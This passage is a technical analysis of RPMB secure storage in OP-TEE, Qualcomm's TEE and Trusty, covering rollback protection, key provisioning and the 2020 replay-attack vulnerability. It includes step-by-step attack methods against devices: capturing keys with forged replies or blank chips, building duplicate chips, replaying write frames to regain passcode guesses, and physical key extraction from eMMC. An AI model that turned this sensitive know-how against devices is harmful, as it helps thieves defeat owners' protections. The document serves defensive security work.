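In the example, suppose the next write produces a directory with the root hash H4, and power fails before OP-TEE updates the RPMB. The flash then holds both the H3 and H4 versions, while the RPMB still holds H3. After the restart, OP-TEE finds the version that matches H3 and continues from there. The last change is lost, but the application had not yet received confirmation that it succeeded. If power fails just after the RPMB update instead, H4 matches and nothing is lost. Because the flash has room for two versions of each block, every 31 blocks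 of data occupy 63 blocks in the layout that Linaro describes.

A hash identifies one state, so unlike the separate counter that Martin proposed, it cannot match two different records after a power cut. If OP-TEE resumes from H3 and then writes something different, the RPMB will contain the hash of the new state, and an attacker who saved a copy of the abandoned H4 version cannot use it.

The two versions can cover a gap of only one update, but the gap could once grow larger because Linux often holds file writes in memory before sending them to the flash. In *tee-supplicant*, Li described power cuts that left a directory more than two generations old on the flash, while the anchor in the RPMB was up to date. Neither version matched the anchor, so OP-TEE returned a security error and the data was lost. The fix was to open the files in a mode that makes Linux finish each write to storage before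 it reports success.

OP-TEE cannot distinguish such an accident from a rollback, because in both cases it finds old files and a newer anchor. A hostile normal world can cause the same failure at any time by confirming file writes and then discarding them. This destroys the data instead of restoring an old version, which is better for a passcode counter but serious for a device that needs its stored keys to work. All trusted applications share the directory, so they all lose access together.

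### Protection levels

GlobalPlatform's specification requires some protection against rollback and grades it by number. Level 100 typically means the TEE relies on the normal world for the protection, and level 1000 that it relies on hardware under its own control. OP-TEE uses level 0 for no protection. The level depends only on the build setting CFG_RPMB_FS, which turns on the store in the RPMB. CFG_REE_FS turns on the ordinary file store and affects where files go but not the level.

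| CFG_REE_FS | CFG_RPMB_FS | Where files go | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Ordinary files, with no anchor | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Ordinary files by default, with an anchor in the RPMB; applications can also choose the RPMB | 1000 |
| No | Yes | The RPMB only | 1000 |

No combination of the two settings gives level 100. A product that uses only OP-TEE's default store has level 0, which on a plain reading is below the minimum protection that GlobalPlatform requires.

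Level 1000 describes how well OP-TEE detects rollback. It does not guarantee that the data will be available when an application needs it, because OP-TEE controls the RPMB only in the sense that it has the key, and the normal world can still cut off access. The level also does not depend on whether the key is secret, so even a test build with a fixed key from OP-TEE's public source code counts as level 1000 if CFG_RPMB_FS is on.

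### Moving the carrier into the Linux kernel

Tee-supplicant is an ordinary program, so it can run only once Linux can launch programs. Some software needs the RPMB sooner. One example is the firmware TPM, a trusted application that does the job of a separate TPM chip and can record what software the device loads as it starts. Another is the storage for UEFI variables, the settings that a device's start-up firmware shares with the operating system. Device makers could include tee-supplicant in the small temporary file system that Linux loads first, but then they had to make everything start in the right order.

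*Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) subsystem* (Wiklander, February 2024) is a proposed set of kernel patches that would let Linux's own storage drivers carry the frames. The kernel would offer OP-TEE each RPMB in turn until OP-TEE found one that already had its key. A device could then have several RPMBs with different owners, and each owner would identify its own by the key.

The OP-TEE part of this work was merged into the kernel from a version posted on 14 August 2024. Wiklander (2024), in *optee*, kept tee-supplicant as a fallback for systems without the new subsystem. The rpmb_routing_model setting shows which route is in use, "kernel" or "user", so start-up software can tell whether to launch tee-supplicant early. The trust relationship did not change, because the kernel, like tee-supplicant, belongs to the normal world and forwards the frames without holding the key.

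The first version worked only with eMMC, although its interface also defined codes for UFS and NVMe. Huo (2025), in *Add OP-TEE based RPMB driver for UFS devices*, extended it to UFS and promised "reliable and deterministic" storage operations from early in start-up. According to the Linux kernel commit log (2026), the maintainer Martin Petersen accepted the driver on 10 November 2025. Ten days later, Petersen merged the full set of patches into the branch for Linux 6.19. The driver does not register devices with Advanced RPMB enabled, so it excludes some of the newest generation of UFS devices.

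The driver also had a problem with devices that follow UFS 2.2 or earlier. They have a single RPMB region and do not report its size in the field that the driver read, so the driver silently skipped the region. On 24 February 2026, Petersen (2026), in *scsi*, accepted a fix into the branch for Linux 7.0. The fix calculates the size from other fields.

Even then, OP-TEE could not use UFS storage without further changes. In *ufs*, Ramirez-Ortiz (July 2026) reported that the first RPMB frame failed every time the device was switched on. A UFS device answers its first command after power-up with a notice that it has just restarted, and Linux passed this notice on as an error instead of retrying. OP-TEE also derives its RPMB key from a 16-byte eMMC device identifier, but UFS identifiers are longer and vary in length. The proposed patches retry the first frame and hash the UFS identifier down to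 16 bytes. They depend on changes to OP-TEE and U-Boot, and were still under review in late August 2026.

Huo's promise of reliable storage was therefore premature for UFS. By mid-2026 Linux had the driver, but phone and board makers still needed unmerged patches to use it with OP-TEE's existing method of deriving keys.

### Error codes outside the HMAC

The HMAC covers the result code inside an RPMB reply. But when OP-TEE requests a storage operation from the normal world, it also receives a separate return code for the whole request, and no key protects that code. GCVE's *CVE-2025-46733* (4 July 2025), an entry in a public vulnerability catalogue, describes how an attacker could exploit this in OP-TEE 4.5.0 and rates the flaw's severity at 7.9 out of 10.

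The attack begins in the normal world, where someone with administrator rights on Linux replaces tee-supplicant with a modified program. When a trusted application makes a storage request, this program sends back a return code that the application's storage library does not expect. Linux and OP-TEE passed such codes along without checking them. GlobalPlatform's specification requires the library to "panic" in this situation, meaning it aborts the application at once.

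For many applications this is only an interruption, and an attacker who controls the normal world can interrupt storage anyway. It is more serious for an application meant to stay in memory between uses, such as the firmware TPM. The firmware TPM keeps registers in memory, called PCRs, that record the software loaded at start-up. Software can add measurements to these registers but must never be able to clear them. After a panic, the firmware TPM reloads with empty registers. The attacker can then enter the measurements of an approved start-up, and the firmware TPM may release secrets meant only for a device running approved software.

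The attack rolls back state in the application's working memory, which neither the write counter nor the anchor protects. The attacker therefore does not need to forge an RPMB frame or restore old data on the flash. OP-TEE's developers have published a fix.

Moving the RPMB frames into the kernel takes tee-supplicant out of the path to the RPMB, so a replacement program can no longer answer RPMB requests. But Wiklander's code still sends tee-supplicant other requests that the kernel does not handle itself, including those for ordinary files. A trusted application that uses the default store therefore still depends on OP-TEE to check the codes that come back.

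## Installing the key and pairing the processor with its storage

Everything OP-TEE does with an RPMB requires the processor and the storage chip to already share an authentication key. Installing that key in the chip is risky because the programming frame carries it unencrypted and the chip accepts a key only once. A leaked key cannot be replaced, and a wrong key makes the block useless for the rest of the chip's life.

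### In the factory or at first boot

A manufacturer can install the key on the production line or let the TEE install it when the product first starts. According to OP-TEE's documentation, installing it during production in a secure environment is the safest choice. An ordinary command-line tool for MMC devices can send the key from the normal world, but the tool needs to have the key, which normally nobody outside OP-TEE should know. The manufacturer can read the processor's HUK and compute the RPMB key from it, but this exposes the HUK, which is more valuable than the RPMB key because the protection of OP-TEE's encrypted files also depends on it.

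Stauffer (2025), a developer working with NXP's i.MX8M processors, described a narrower method on OP-TEE's mailing list. A special build of OP-TEE outputs the RPMB key without revealing the HUK. The manufacturer programs that key with the usual tool and can also keep a copy in a production database. The key will match the one OP-TEE later computes, whatever build options the manufacturer chose. However, anyone who copies the database can forge writes for every device listed in it. Jerome Forissier, an OP-TEE developer, encouraged Stauffer to submit the code.

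If the TEE installs the key itself, as Qualcomm's does, no factory equipment needs access to the key. Fukami, Buurke and Geradts (2024), in *Exploiting RPMB authentication in a closed source TEE implementation*, reverse-engineered the version of Qualcomm's TEE on a phone from 2015. At start-up, this TEE checks whether the storage chip has a key. If the chip has none, the TEE reads a fuse in the processor that records whether the TEE has ever programmed one, and sends the key only if it hasn't. Harshal Dev, a Qualcomm engineer, wrote in October 2026 that the company's TEE generates the key and that nothing else has access to it.

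The key still crosses the circuit board unencrypted, so its secrecy depends on where the first boot takes place. Phone makers can do the first boot in the factory, and Fukami and colleagues describe key programming as taking place in a secure environment before the phone ships. The two methods therefore differ less in practice than they seem to. It matters more whether a product can still be made to send its key after it has left the factory.

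### OP-TEE's warnings

OP-TEE installs the key itself if the developer builds it with the option CFG_RPMB_WRITE_KEY. The documentation restricts this option to test and development environments, because OP-TEE has to send the programming frame containing the key to the normal world. Forissier told Stauffer that the option began as a quick solution for development, especially for automated tests on the QEMU emulator. OP-TEE's developers deliberately left key writing out of the newer interface, which sends frames through the Linux kernel, so a product that uses the option still needs tee-supplicant.

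An attacker who controls Linux can exploit the option at any start-up. When OP-TEE requests the chip's write counter, the attacker replies in the chip's place with result code 07h, "key not yet programmed". A chip without a key cannot compute an HMAC, so OP-TEE cannot check this reply. It then sends a programming frame, and the attacker reads the key from it without having to involve the real chip.

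Restricting the option to a special factory build also carries a risk. The processor runs that build because the maker signed it, so an attacker who recovers a copy from one device can run it on every other device of the same model. The documentation calls this "class breakage". Stauffer's build, which gives out the key on request, would carry the same risk if the maker signed it the same way. Makers can reduce the risk by raising the minimum software version after production, so finished products won't run the factory build.

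Writing the key automatically can also go wrong without an attacker. On a board with two storage devices, Linux names them in the order it finds them, and that order can change between boots or differ from the bootloader's. OP-TEE may then write its key permanently into the wrong device. Developers can prevent this by giving tee-supplicant the identifier of the intended chip.

The other warnings concern keys that are not secret. With CFG_RPMB_TESTKEY, OP-TEE uses a fixed key from its public source code. Linaro's *derive_rpmb_key.py* (2023), a script that computes RPMB keys for OP-TEE, prints this test key on request, with a notice that it is the same for all devices. The weakness is harder to spot on platforms where OP-TEE cannot read the HUK and uses a constant instead. Each storage chip still gets a different key, but anyone can compute it, because the only other input is the chip's identifier,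 which is not secret. A software update cannot fix a product that ships with either kind of key, because the chip will not accept another key.

### How OP-TEE derives the key

Every eMMC chip has a 16-byte identifier called the CID, which includes its serial number. OP-TEE combines it with the HUK:

- RPMB key = HMAC(HUK, four zero bytes followed by the CID with two of its bytes set to zero)

The HMAC uses SHA-256, so the result is 32 bytes long, the length of an authentication key. The four zero bytes are a code for the key's purpose, and a compatibility mode for older installations leaves them out. The two cleared bytes are byte 9, which holds the product revision, and byte 15, which holds a checksum of the identifier. They are probably cleared because a firmware update might change the revision, and the key must not change with it.

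Each pairing of processor and storage chip produces a different key. Nobody can derive the HUK from the RPMB key, so Stauffer's method reveals less than reading out the HUK would.

Some platforms replace OP-TEE's standard key derivation function with their own. Linaro's script warns against running it for those platforms. A manufacturer who ignored the warning would program a key that OP-TEE never computes, and could not replace it.

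### How switching on secure boot can lock a processor out

Some processors, including the i.MX8M according to Stauffer, produce a different HUK depending on whether they enforce secure boot. A board that accepts unsigned software would let anyone run a program that reads the HUK, so the hardware gives it a different value from the one the finished product will use.

Suppose an engineer tests a new board before enabling secure boot. OP-TEE reads the HUK, derives a key from it and programs that key into the storage chip, and the test succeeds. The engineer then blows the fuses that enforce secure boot. The HUK changes, and OP-TEE derives a different key. The chip still has the old key, so it answers every write with an authentication failure. OP-TEE also rejects the chip's replies because their HMACs do not match. The engineer can neither reprogram the key nor restore the fuses. The usual fix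 is to replace the storage chip.

OP-TEE guards against this with a function named plat_rpmb_key_is_ready(), which each platform must implement with its own rule. OP-TEE writes a key only if the build option is on and this function allows it, so the platform can hold back the key until secure boot is active. On i.MX8M, the safeguard prevents developers from testing automatic key writing on an open board. Stauffer wanted to read out the key partly so that developers could program such boards by hand.

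### Having the key and being the right device

A reply with the right nonce and a valid HMAC proves that the replying device has the key. Designers usually also want to know that the device is the one the manufacturer paired with this processor. The reply proves this only if exactly one device has ever received the key.

RPMB frames have no field for the device's identity, and a chip stores any 32 bytes as its key without checking them against its CID. The key is tied to a particular chip only on the processor's side, where OP-TEE uses the CID to derive it. This tie is weak because OP-TEE receives the CID from the normal world and cannot authenticate it. An attacker who controls Linux can connect one chip and report the CID of another.

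A fuse like Qualcomm's, which records that the processor has already installed a key, is supposed to strengthen the pairing. So is a key that depends on the storage chip's identifier, as in OP-TEE. How much these measures help depends on what someone connects to the processor.

### A blank chip

Suppose a thief has a phone whose TEE installs the key automatically. The thief replaces the storage chip with a new one of the same model and records the signals on its pins while the phone starts. The TEE detects that the chip has no key and sends the programming frame, which contains the key. If the processor always computes the same key, the thief now has the original chip's key. The thief can then put the original chip back and sign a write that sets the passcode record to three remaining attempts.

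Fukami and colleagues point out that this attack might work on the Qualcomm phone if its TEE programmed the key more than once. The TEE computes the key from fixed values and a secret in the processor, so the key is always the same. They think the fuse is most likely there to prevent this attack. It works because it is inside the processor, where neither a blank chip nor a forged "no key" message can reset it.

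The fuse does not protect the key the one time it crosses the board. Designers also have to decide when to blow the fuse. If the processor blows it after sending the key, an attacker who cuts the power between the two steps can make the processor send the key again. If the processor blows it first, an accidental power cut before the key is sent leaves the processor permanently unable to install one. Sending the key first makes sense in a secure factory, where no attacker is present to cut the power, as long as the factory then checks that every fuse has blown.

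A key bound to the chip identifier (CID) gives weaker protection. A blank chip has its own CID, so an OP-TEE build that writes keys automatically would send a key that does not work on the original chip. But the thief can replace that CID with the original's before it reaches OP-TEE, either in Linux or with a small device on the wires, and OP-TEE then computes and sends the original's key. A build without CFG_RPMB_WRITE_KEY is safe from both versions of the attack because it never sends a key.

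### A duplicate with the same key

An attacker might get the key from a factory database or from the storage chip itself, since researchers have extracted keys from real chips. The attacker can then buy a new chip, whose write counter is at zero, and program the stolen key into it. Harmless writes raise the counter to just below the value the attacker wants. At a hundred writes per second, reaching 100,000 takes about 17 minutes. The last few writes fill the data area with an old copy of the original chip's contents, which anyone could have read without the key.

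An attacker with the key can already change the data in the original chip, but the duplicate also lets them turn back the write counter, which is impossible on the original. This defeats designs such as Martin's Git archive, which uses the counter as the version number. If the original's counter has reached 43, the attacker can connect a duplicate whose counter is at 41, along with a copy of the disk from version 41, and every check succeeds. OP-TEE's anchor is easier to defeat, because the attacker can write an old root hash to the original chip.

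A fuse that records past provisioning does not protect against the duplicate, because the duplicate already has a key and the processor will not try to install one. OP-TEE binds the key to the device's CID, so if the duplicate reports its own CID, OP-TEE derives a different key and rejects the replies. An attacker can get past this check by making the duplicate report the original's CID.

The duplicate can also be software. Tee-supplicant includes a test mode that emulates an RPMB, and an attacker with the stolen key could modify it to start at any counter value and report any CID. On systems where the kernel carries the frames, the attacker would have to modify the kernel instead.

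The processor could detect a lower counter if it stored the last value, but it has no rewritable permanent memory for that. Fukami and colleagues found that the Qualcomm TEE reads the counter from the chip at start-up and holds it only in volatile memory. They found no evidence that the TEE compares the counter with a stored value. After a failed write, it reads the counter again and uses the new value, so it might not detect a swap while the phone is running either.

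A designer could use fuses for a coarse check, for example by blowing one after every 10,000 writes. The processor would then reject a duplicate whose counter was far too low, but an attacker could still roll the storage back by up to 10,000 writes.

A storage device with its own private key and a manufacturer's certificate could give stronger proof of its identity by signing a fresh challenge from the processor. Stenfort and colleagues ask for signed proof of identity in data-centre drives, but the RPMB commands do not provide it. The processor would have to check the signature separately and make sure that the device that signed is the one answering its RPMB requests.

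### An honest repair

Storage chips wear out, and a repairer may have to fit a new one. The processor cannot distinguish this replacement from the thief's blank chip, so a fuse that blocks one blocks both. On the phone that Fukami and colleagues studied, the TEE would not install a second key. It also has to read a counter from the RPMB to authenticate its keystore, the encrypted store that holds the disk encryption key. The repairer would probably have to replace the processor and the storage together.

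If the processor fails and the storage chip survives, the replacement processor derives a different key and cannot install it, because the chip already has one. The new processor can still use the chip's ordinary storage but not its RPMB. The same is true of a used chip from another board.

A manufacturer that kept a copy of the key can get around the fuse by programming the new chip at a service centre. The centre can then write the saved data back and raise the counter to its old value. This is the same procedure as making a duplicate, so anyone who can restore a device this way can also roll it back without the processor detecting it. The manufacturer therefore has to control who can use the keys, and may want the product to erase the user's secrets after every such repair.

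Binding keys to the chip's identifier (CID) makes repair easier. Under OP-TEE's scheme, the new chip gets a new key, which the manufacturer can install without exposing the old one. But the old chip remains valid, because OP-TEE computes the key from the HUK and whatever CID it receives, and keeps no record of which chip is current. An owner could report a working chip as faulty, have it replaced and ask for the old part back. The owner would then have two chips that the processor accepts, each with its own data and counter, and could restore an old state by swapping them without learning either key.

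This seems to be the scheme's most serious gap when the person with physical access is the owner. The repairer can close it by destroying the old chip. If the old chip still works, the TEE could also write a "retired" marker into its data area before the repairer removes it, but software would then have to check for the marker at every start.

### A fixed-length identifier for UFS

UFS devices have no CID, so Linux has to give OP-TEE some other identifier, and it has to be unique. If two devices attached to the same processor had the same identifier, OP-TEE would derive the same key for both, and replies from one would pass for replies from the other. Nobody would have to steal a key to create a duplicate. (Two phones with the same identifier would be less of a problem, because their HUKs differ.)

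Linux developers needed several attempts to find a suitable UFS identifier for deriving the key. In September 2025, Huo planned to use the device's serial number, cut to 15 characters. Wiklander objected in October that a UFS serial number is guaranteed to be unique only in combination with the manufacturer and product name, and that these fields together can be much longer than 16 bytes. OP-TEE also clears two bytes of the identifier before deriving the key. One of them, byte 9, is the product revision in an eMMC identifier but would be an ordinary character in a shortened serial number, so two serial numbers that differed only there would produce the same key.

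Huo answered that some vendors guarantee unique serial numbers, and that the driver told a device's RPMB regions apart by adding the region number at the end. Wiklander replied that a generic driver should not rely on what only some vendors do, and asked how Huo could be sure that the region number did not overwrite part of the serial number.

Huo then switched to a longer text that combines the manufacturer, specification version, model name, serial number, device version and manufacturing date. The driver adds the region number. This made the identifier unique but too long for OP-TEE's derivation, which expects exactly 16 bytes. In the case that Ramirez-Ortiz worked on, the identifier ran to 88 characters.

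The patches of July 2026 use BLAKE2b, a standard hash function, to shorten the text to a 16-byte value that OP-TEE can treat like a CID. Each region still gets its own key, because the region number is part of the text. The chance that two given identifiers produce the same value is about 1 in 2^128, or 1 in 2^112 if OP-TEE keeps clearing two of the bytes. Ramirez-Ortiz posted the first version on 15 July with the related function BLAKE2s, then switched to BLAKE2b five days later because U-Boot has to compute the same identifier and already included BLAKE2b. A later version has approving reviews from Huo at the memory maker Micron and Stanley Jhu at Google.

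Hashing shortens the identifier but doesn't make it more trustworthy, because Linux still supplies it. An attacker who controls the kernel can report a false one, as with eMMC.

The key now also depends on every character of Huo's text and on the choice of hash function. Ramirez-Ortiz notes that both must stay the same. If a later kernel changed either, OP-TEE would derive a new key while the storage device still had the old one. This would cause the same lockout as switching on secure boot too late, but it could affect every updated device at once. Huo had already added a comment to the driver's code warning developers about changing the format.

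A firmware update to the storage device might cause the same problem. OP-TEE ignores the product revision of an eMMC chip, but the UFS text includes the device version. If an update changed the version, the device would no longer work with its processor's key.

The move to the hash is a change of this kind. In the discussion of Ramirez-Ortiz's patch, Wiklander warned that the change would break the interface for anyone already using the long identifier, though nothing in OP-TEE's published code used that identifier yet.

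## When the processor cannot tell whether a write succeeded

In November 2020 Rotem Sela and Brian Mastenbrook of the storage maker Western Digital disclosed that an attacker between a processor and a storage chip can cause a mismatch between what the processor records as stored and what the chip has actually stored, without knowing the key the two devices share. The weakness is in the protocol, not in any one chip. *CVE-2020-13799 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists all versions of eMMC, UFS and NVMe as affected.

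Western Digital's *Replay Attack Vulnerabilities in RPMB Protocol Applications* (2020) explains that this uncertainty arises because the protocol "fails to ensure freshness of write requests and responses". Neither a write request nor its reply contains a nonce. Hatleback's note for the CERT Coordination Center, *Replay Protected Memory Block protocol does not adequately defend against replay attacks* (2020), says that the processor may believe a write failed when it succeeded, or that the chip stored one piece of data when it stored another.

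### Two writes signed with the same counter value

Suppose again that a phone keeps its passcode record at address 0010h. The record reads "attempts left: 2" and the write counter is at 41. An attacker who controls Linux on the phone, and therefore every frame, later steals the phone.

1. The owner enters the right passcode. The phone signs write A, "attempts left: 3", with the counter value 41. The attacker keeps the frame.
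2. The attacker changes one byte in a copy of A and sends the copy to the chip. The HMAC does not match, so the chip stores nothing and returns code 0002h, an authentication failure, with a valid HMAC of its own. The attacker passes this reply on, and the phone concludes that A failed.
3. The attacker steals the phone and guesses a passcode. The phone lowers the count before it checks the guess, so it signs write B, "attempts left: 1". The counter is still at 41, so B also contains 41.
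4. The attacker discards B and sends the original A. It passes all the chip's checks. The chip stores "attempts left: 3", raises its counter to 42 and reports success.
5. The phone takes this reply as confirmation of B. It checks the guess, finds it wrong and believes that one attempt is left.

The success reply contains the result code 0000h, the address 0010h, the counter value 42 and an HMAC. If the chip had stored B, the reply would be identical, including the HMAC, because the same key and input always produce the same checksum. The phone therefore cannot tell from the reply which record the chip holds.

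When the phone restarts, it reads the record with a fresh nonce and gets "attempts left: 3". That reply is genuine and current, and the wrong guess has not reduced the number of attempts left. The thief can use A only once, because the counter is now at 42. If the phone compares the address in the reply with the one it requested, the trick also needs two writes to the same address.

*System, device and method for writing data to protected region* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a Samsung patent, describes both parts of the attack message by message. In one version, the attacker uses an altered request to obtain a failure reply, delivers the original request, and then gives the processor the failure reply. In the other, the attacker holds back a first request, waits for a second, and delivers the first in its place. The trace above combines the false failure from the first version with the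 substitution from the second, and adds illustrative counter values and passcode records.

Malware that controls Linux should be enough for the attack, so Hatleback's assumption that the attacker has physical access to the device seems too narrow. Western Digital counts designs as vulnerable if an untrusted operating system carries the commands for a TEE, as in OP-TEE and Trusty. In the Samsung patent, the attacker works in software, in or below the device driver.

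Western Digital also warns about storage devices that use the RPMB to control write protection. Suppose a processor signs a request to unlock a region, receives a false failure message, and later signs a request to lock the region, using the same counter value. An attacker can then deliver the first request, which leaves the region unlocked while the processor treats it as locked.

### Who was affected and what they changed

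Hatleback lists Google, Intel and MediaTek as affected. Western Digital adds Samsung and Nvidia, and *CVE-2020-13799* (2020), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds OP-TEE.

| Party | CVE number | Published response or affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | CVE-2020-0436 | No advisory found in November 2020; Trusty's public code contains countermeasures |
| Intel | CVE-2020-12355 | Firmware update for its Trusted Execution Engine; versions before 4.0.30 affected |
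| MediaTek | CVE-2020-13799 | No advisory found in November 2020; customers had to contact the company |
| Samsung | CVE-2020-35551 | Entry SVE-2020-18100, December 2020, for phones with Exynos processors |
| Nvidia | CVE-2021-1067 | Separate advisory |
| OP-TEE | CVE-2020-13799 | Versions up to and including 3.11.0 affected |

Intel's *2020.2 IPU* (2020) rates the company's flaw at 5.3 out of 10 and says that an attacker with physical access could use it to gain privileges. INCIBE rates the general weakness at 6.8. SecurityWeek's *Western Digital Finds Replay Attack Protection Flaw Affecting Multiple Vendors* reported that neither Google nor MediaTek appeared to have released an advisory. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2020-35551* (2020), the Samsung flaw affected phones running Android 8, 9 and 10.

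The OP-TEE entry gives 3.11.0 as its limit, but the next version may not have contained a fix. Snyk's *Replay Attack Affecting op-tee/optee_os package* (2022) lists no fixed version, so a device maker would have to check how its own version of OP-TEE handles a failed write.

The records also differ on Western Digital. Hatleback lists the company as not affected, while INCIBE lists the firmware of three of its iNAND storage products. Both listings are understandable because the chips follow a flawed protocol, but the practical fix belongs in the processor's software. Western Digital told customers to get updates from the makers of their processors or TEEs, and recommended changes to how these start up and handle errors.

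### A rule for the processor

Those changes amount to a rule with two parts:

1. Never sign two different writes for one counter value. To retry a write, send the identical frame again.
2. After any doubtful result, read back the counter and then the data, each with a fresh nonce.

After the false report that A failed, the phone in the trace would read the counter and get 41, which means the chip has not stored A yet. The attacker can still deliver A, because nothing in the protocol cancels a signed frame. The phone must therefore keep sending A until the counter reaches 42, and only then sign B with the value 42. If the attacker delivers the saved copy of A in the meantime, it does no harm, because the phone is trying to store the same record.

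If the chip had stored A before the attacker reported a failure, the phone would read 42 and find "attempts left: 3" at the address. Only one write contained 41, so the phone could infer that A had succeeded.

The first part of the rule is too strict for a chip with a worn-out block. If the chip can never store A at that address, a phone that follows the rule can never proceed to another write. The phone must instead sign a different write with the value 41 and rely on reading the data back to determine which write the chip accepted.

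Google's Trusty takes this looser approach throughout. Its code (Android Open Source Project, 2015) allows a new write after a failed one, but does not accept a success reply for the new write until it has read the data back. In the trace, Trusty would read "attempts left: 3" instead of the expected 1, then block all further reads and writes until the device restarts or remounts the file system. The thief gains no free guess as long as the phone waits for this check before it tests the passcode.

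An older version of Trusty in the Android Open Source Project (2015) already read the data back, but it aborted whenever a reply contained the counter-failure error code. It checked that code before the HMAC, so a forged reply could stop it. The newer version requests the counter from the chip with a fresh nonce. If the counter has gone up, the chip accepted some write, though possibly an earlier attempt. Trusty then rewrites the superblock, the block that describes the current state of the file system, before it writes anything else. Google can test this case with a software RPMB emulator, also in the Android Open Source Project, that stores a write and then deliberately reports failure.

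The superblock matters because Trusty may have reported to an application that a change failed when the chip had stored it. Trusty's in-memory list of free blocks would then be wrong, and the next write could overwrite data that the stored file system still uses.

### What a power cut does to the rule

The processor can follow the first part of the rule only while it has a record of what it has signed, and a power cut erases that record. After a restart, the processor may read 41 from the counter while an attacker holds write A, which it no longer has any record of signing. If it then signs B with 41, it breaks the rule and cannot detect that it has done so.

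Trusty therefore treats the first write after every start as doubtful, even if the previous session ended normally. After the chip reports success, Trusty reads the data back. If the data match, the counter has reached 42 and A is useless. Later writes need no extra read unless another error occurs.

This works only if the attacker holds frames for a single counter value. If the phone believed a forged counter failure and moved from 41 to 42 while the chip stayed at 41, the attacker could collect a frame for each value. After a restart, the attacker could let the first write through, wait for the phone to verify it, and then substitute the old frame for 42 for the second write, which the phone does not verify. The phone must therefore take a new counter value only from an authenticated reading. For the same reason, Trusty sends one write at a time. Its developers note that a version that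 sent several at once would have to verify as many writes after each start as any earlier version could have left unfinished.

The order of the two reads also matters. If the phone read the record first, it might get "attempts left: 2". The attacker could then deliver A, and the phone would read 42 from the counter. It would wrongly match 42 with the old record, and its next write would succeed without revealing the mistake. If the phone reads the counter first and gets 41, a later delivery of A makes the phone's next write fail or fail verification. Trusty reads the counter first.

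Even then, the attacker can deliver A in place of B and cut the power before the phone reads the data back. At the next start, the phone finds A with the counter at 42, and everything looks normal. This is less serious than a full rollback, because A is newer than the last record the phone confirmed. The attacker can choose which unconfirmed write takes effect, but cannot restore a record that a confirmed write has replaced. Software can tolerate this if it waits for the read-back before acting on a write and can handle the case where a write it reported as failed still takes effect later.

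### A carrier that never replies

Neither part of the rule helps if the carrier stops responding. The phone needs the same carrier to read the counter and the data as it does to write them, so it cannot find out whether the chip stored A. Waiting longer does not resolve the uncertainty, because the attacker can deliver A a year later if the counter is still at 41.

A phone that cannot tell whether a write succeeded must either stop or continue. If it stops, the attacker has denied the owner its use. At least one affected vendor confirmed to CERT that denial of service was possible, according to Hatleback. If the phone continues and keeps new records in its working memory, the next power cut erases them and returns the phone to the last record in the chip, so the attacker has rolled it back without replaying anything. A passcode check should therefore refuse further guesses until the chip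 confirms the new count, even though this lets anyone who controls the carrier lock the owner out.

A time limit on replies lets the phone report an error instead of waiting forever, but the error does not prove that the write failed. Software also should not assume that a write succeeded just because it sent one. Werling and colleagues exploited a related mistake in AMD firmware, which did not check that a similar counter in a PC had increased.

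### Have later standards fixed the protocol?

In a Samsung patent, Hong and colleagues propose putting a nonce in the write request and its reply. Write requests already have an unused nonce field, so the layout would not have to change. In the trace, A and B would contain different nonces. When the chip stored A, its reply would contain A's nonce, so the phone would not accept it as confirmation of B. The chip would still hold A, however, so the phone would still need to read the record to find out what it contains. Samsung first applied for the patent in Korea in July 2020, four months before the public disclosure.

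The published standards have not clearly adopted such a fix. Revision 2.0e of the NVMe specification, from 2024, still has no nonce in write requests or their replies. SD cards gained the RPMB in February 2022, more than a year after the disclosure, and the SD Association's white paper recommends it as a defense against downgrade attacks without mentioning the weakness.

Advanced RPMB in UFS 4.0 shortens the exchange, but this alone does not prevent the attack, because someone who controls the carrier can still hold back the whole command. Synopsys's only example of the new exchange is key programming, so it does not show whether a write reply now includes a nonce.

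Samsung applied for another patent on a remedy for UFS in November 2024. Prosecution Insights' *Universal Flash Storage Device for Preventing Replay Attack* describes a chip that stores an index from each write request that fails authentication and refuses any later request with the same index. If the altered copy of A in the trace kept A's index, the chip would also refuse the original. A US patent examiner rejected the claims in March 2026, mainly because they seemed obvious given earlier patent filings, including the one by Hong and colleagues. The application was still pending in late May.

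## Physical attacks on the storage chip

Reading data back after a doubtful write helps the processor only if the storage chip works correctly. The RPMB protocol assumes that the chip keeps its authentication key secret and refuses every write with a wrong HMAC. In 2024, researchers at the Netherlands Forensic Institute published two studies in which commercial eMMC chips did neither.

### How the Blackphone 2 used the block

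The first study began when Fukami and colleagues accidentally wiped a Blackphone 2, a 2015 Android phone designed for privacy. They had made too many wrong guesses while developing a way to guess its password. They restored its flash storage from a backup, but the phone still could not decrypt the user's data.

To find out why, they reverse-engineered Qualcomm's TEE, which keeps the disk encryption key and the number of failed passwords in an encrypted keystore on the ordinary flash. Each keystore entry has an HMAC that covers the encrypted data and an anti-rollback number, which the TEE stores in the RPMB. The TEE writes this number as ordinary data, separate from the write counter that the storage chip increments itself. After thirty wrong passwords, the TEE deletes the disk key from the keystore and adds one to the anti-rollback number. An old copy of the keystore still contains the disk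 key, but the TEE rejects it because its HMAC covers the old number.

This design protects the wipe but apparently not the limit on guesses that triggers it. In a later test, thirty wrong guesses and the resulting wipe raised the anti-rollback number by only one. A thief who stopped at 29 guesses and restored the flash should therefore find the old keystore still valid and its failure count back at zero. Fukami and colleagues agree that Skorobogatov's attack on the iPhone 5c would in theory work on this phone too. They needed to break the RPMB only because their phone had already wiped itself.

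### Reading the key from the flash

The processor can reach the flash memory dies in an eMMC package only through the package's controller, and no standard command returns the key. But the Blackphone's Hynix storage package also has contacts outside the standard interface that connect directly to the flash dies.

The researchers obtained several packages with the same part number and programmed their own key into one while recording what the controller wrote to the flash. They then read the flash through the extra contacts and removed the scrambling pattern that the controller applies to stored data. They found the key in plain text in more than one place. A package from a Blackphone had its key in the same location.

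They tested the whole attack on another Blackphone 2:

1. They copied the flash and the RPMB. The anti-rollback number was 16, and the write counter showed 155 writes.
2. They entered thirty wrong passwords. The phone wiped itself and raised the number to 17.
3. They restored only the ordinary flash. The phone started and accepted the right password, but reported that it could not decrypt the data. Starting up in this state raised the number to 18.
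4. They restored the flash again and used the extracted key to write 16 back into the RPMB. The phone started with its original data intact.

The phone from the accident took longer because nobody had copied its RPMB before the wipe. Repeated attempts to restore the phone had raised the number in its RPMB from 10 to 20, according to Fukami's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Effective Mobile Forensics Through Exploiting the Memory Security*, which covers both studies. The researchers had to lower the number in steps until it matched the restored keystore.

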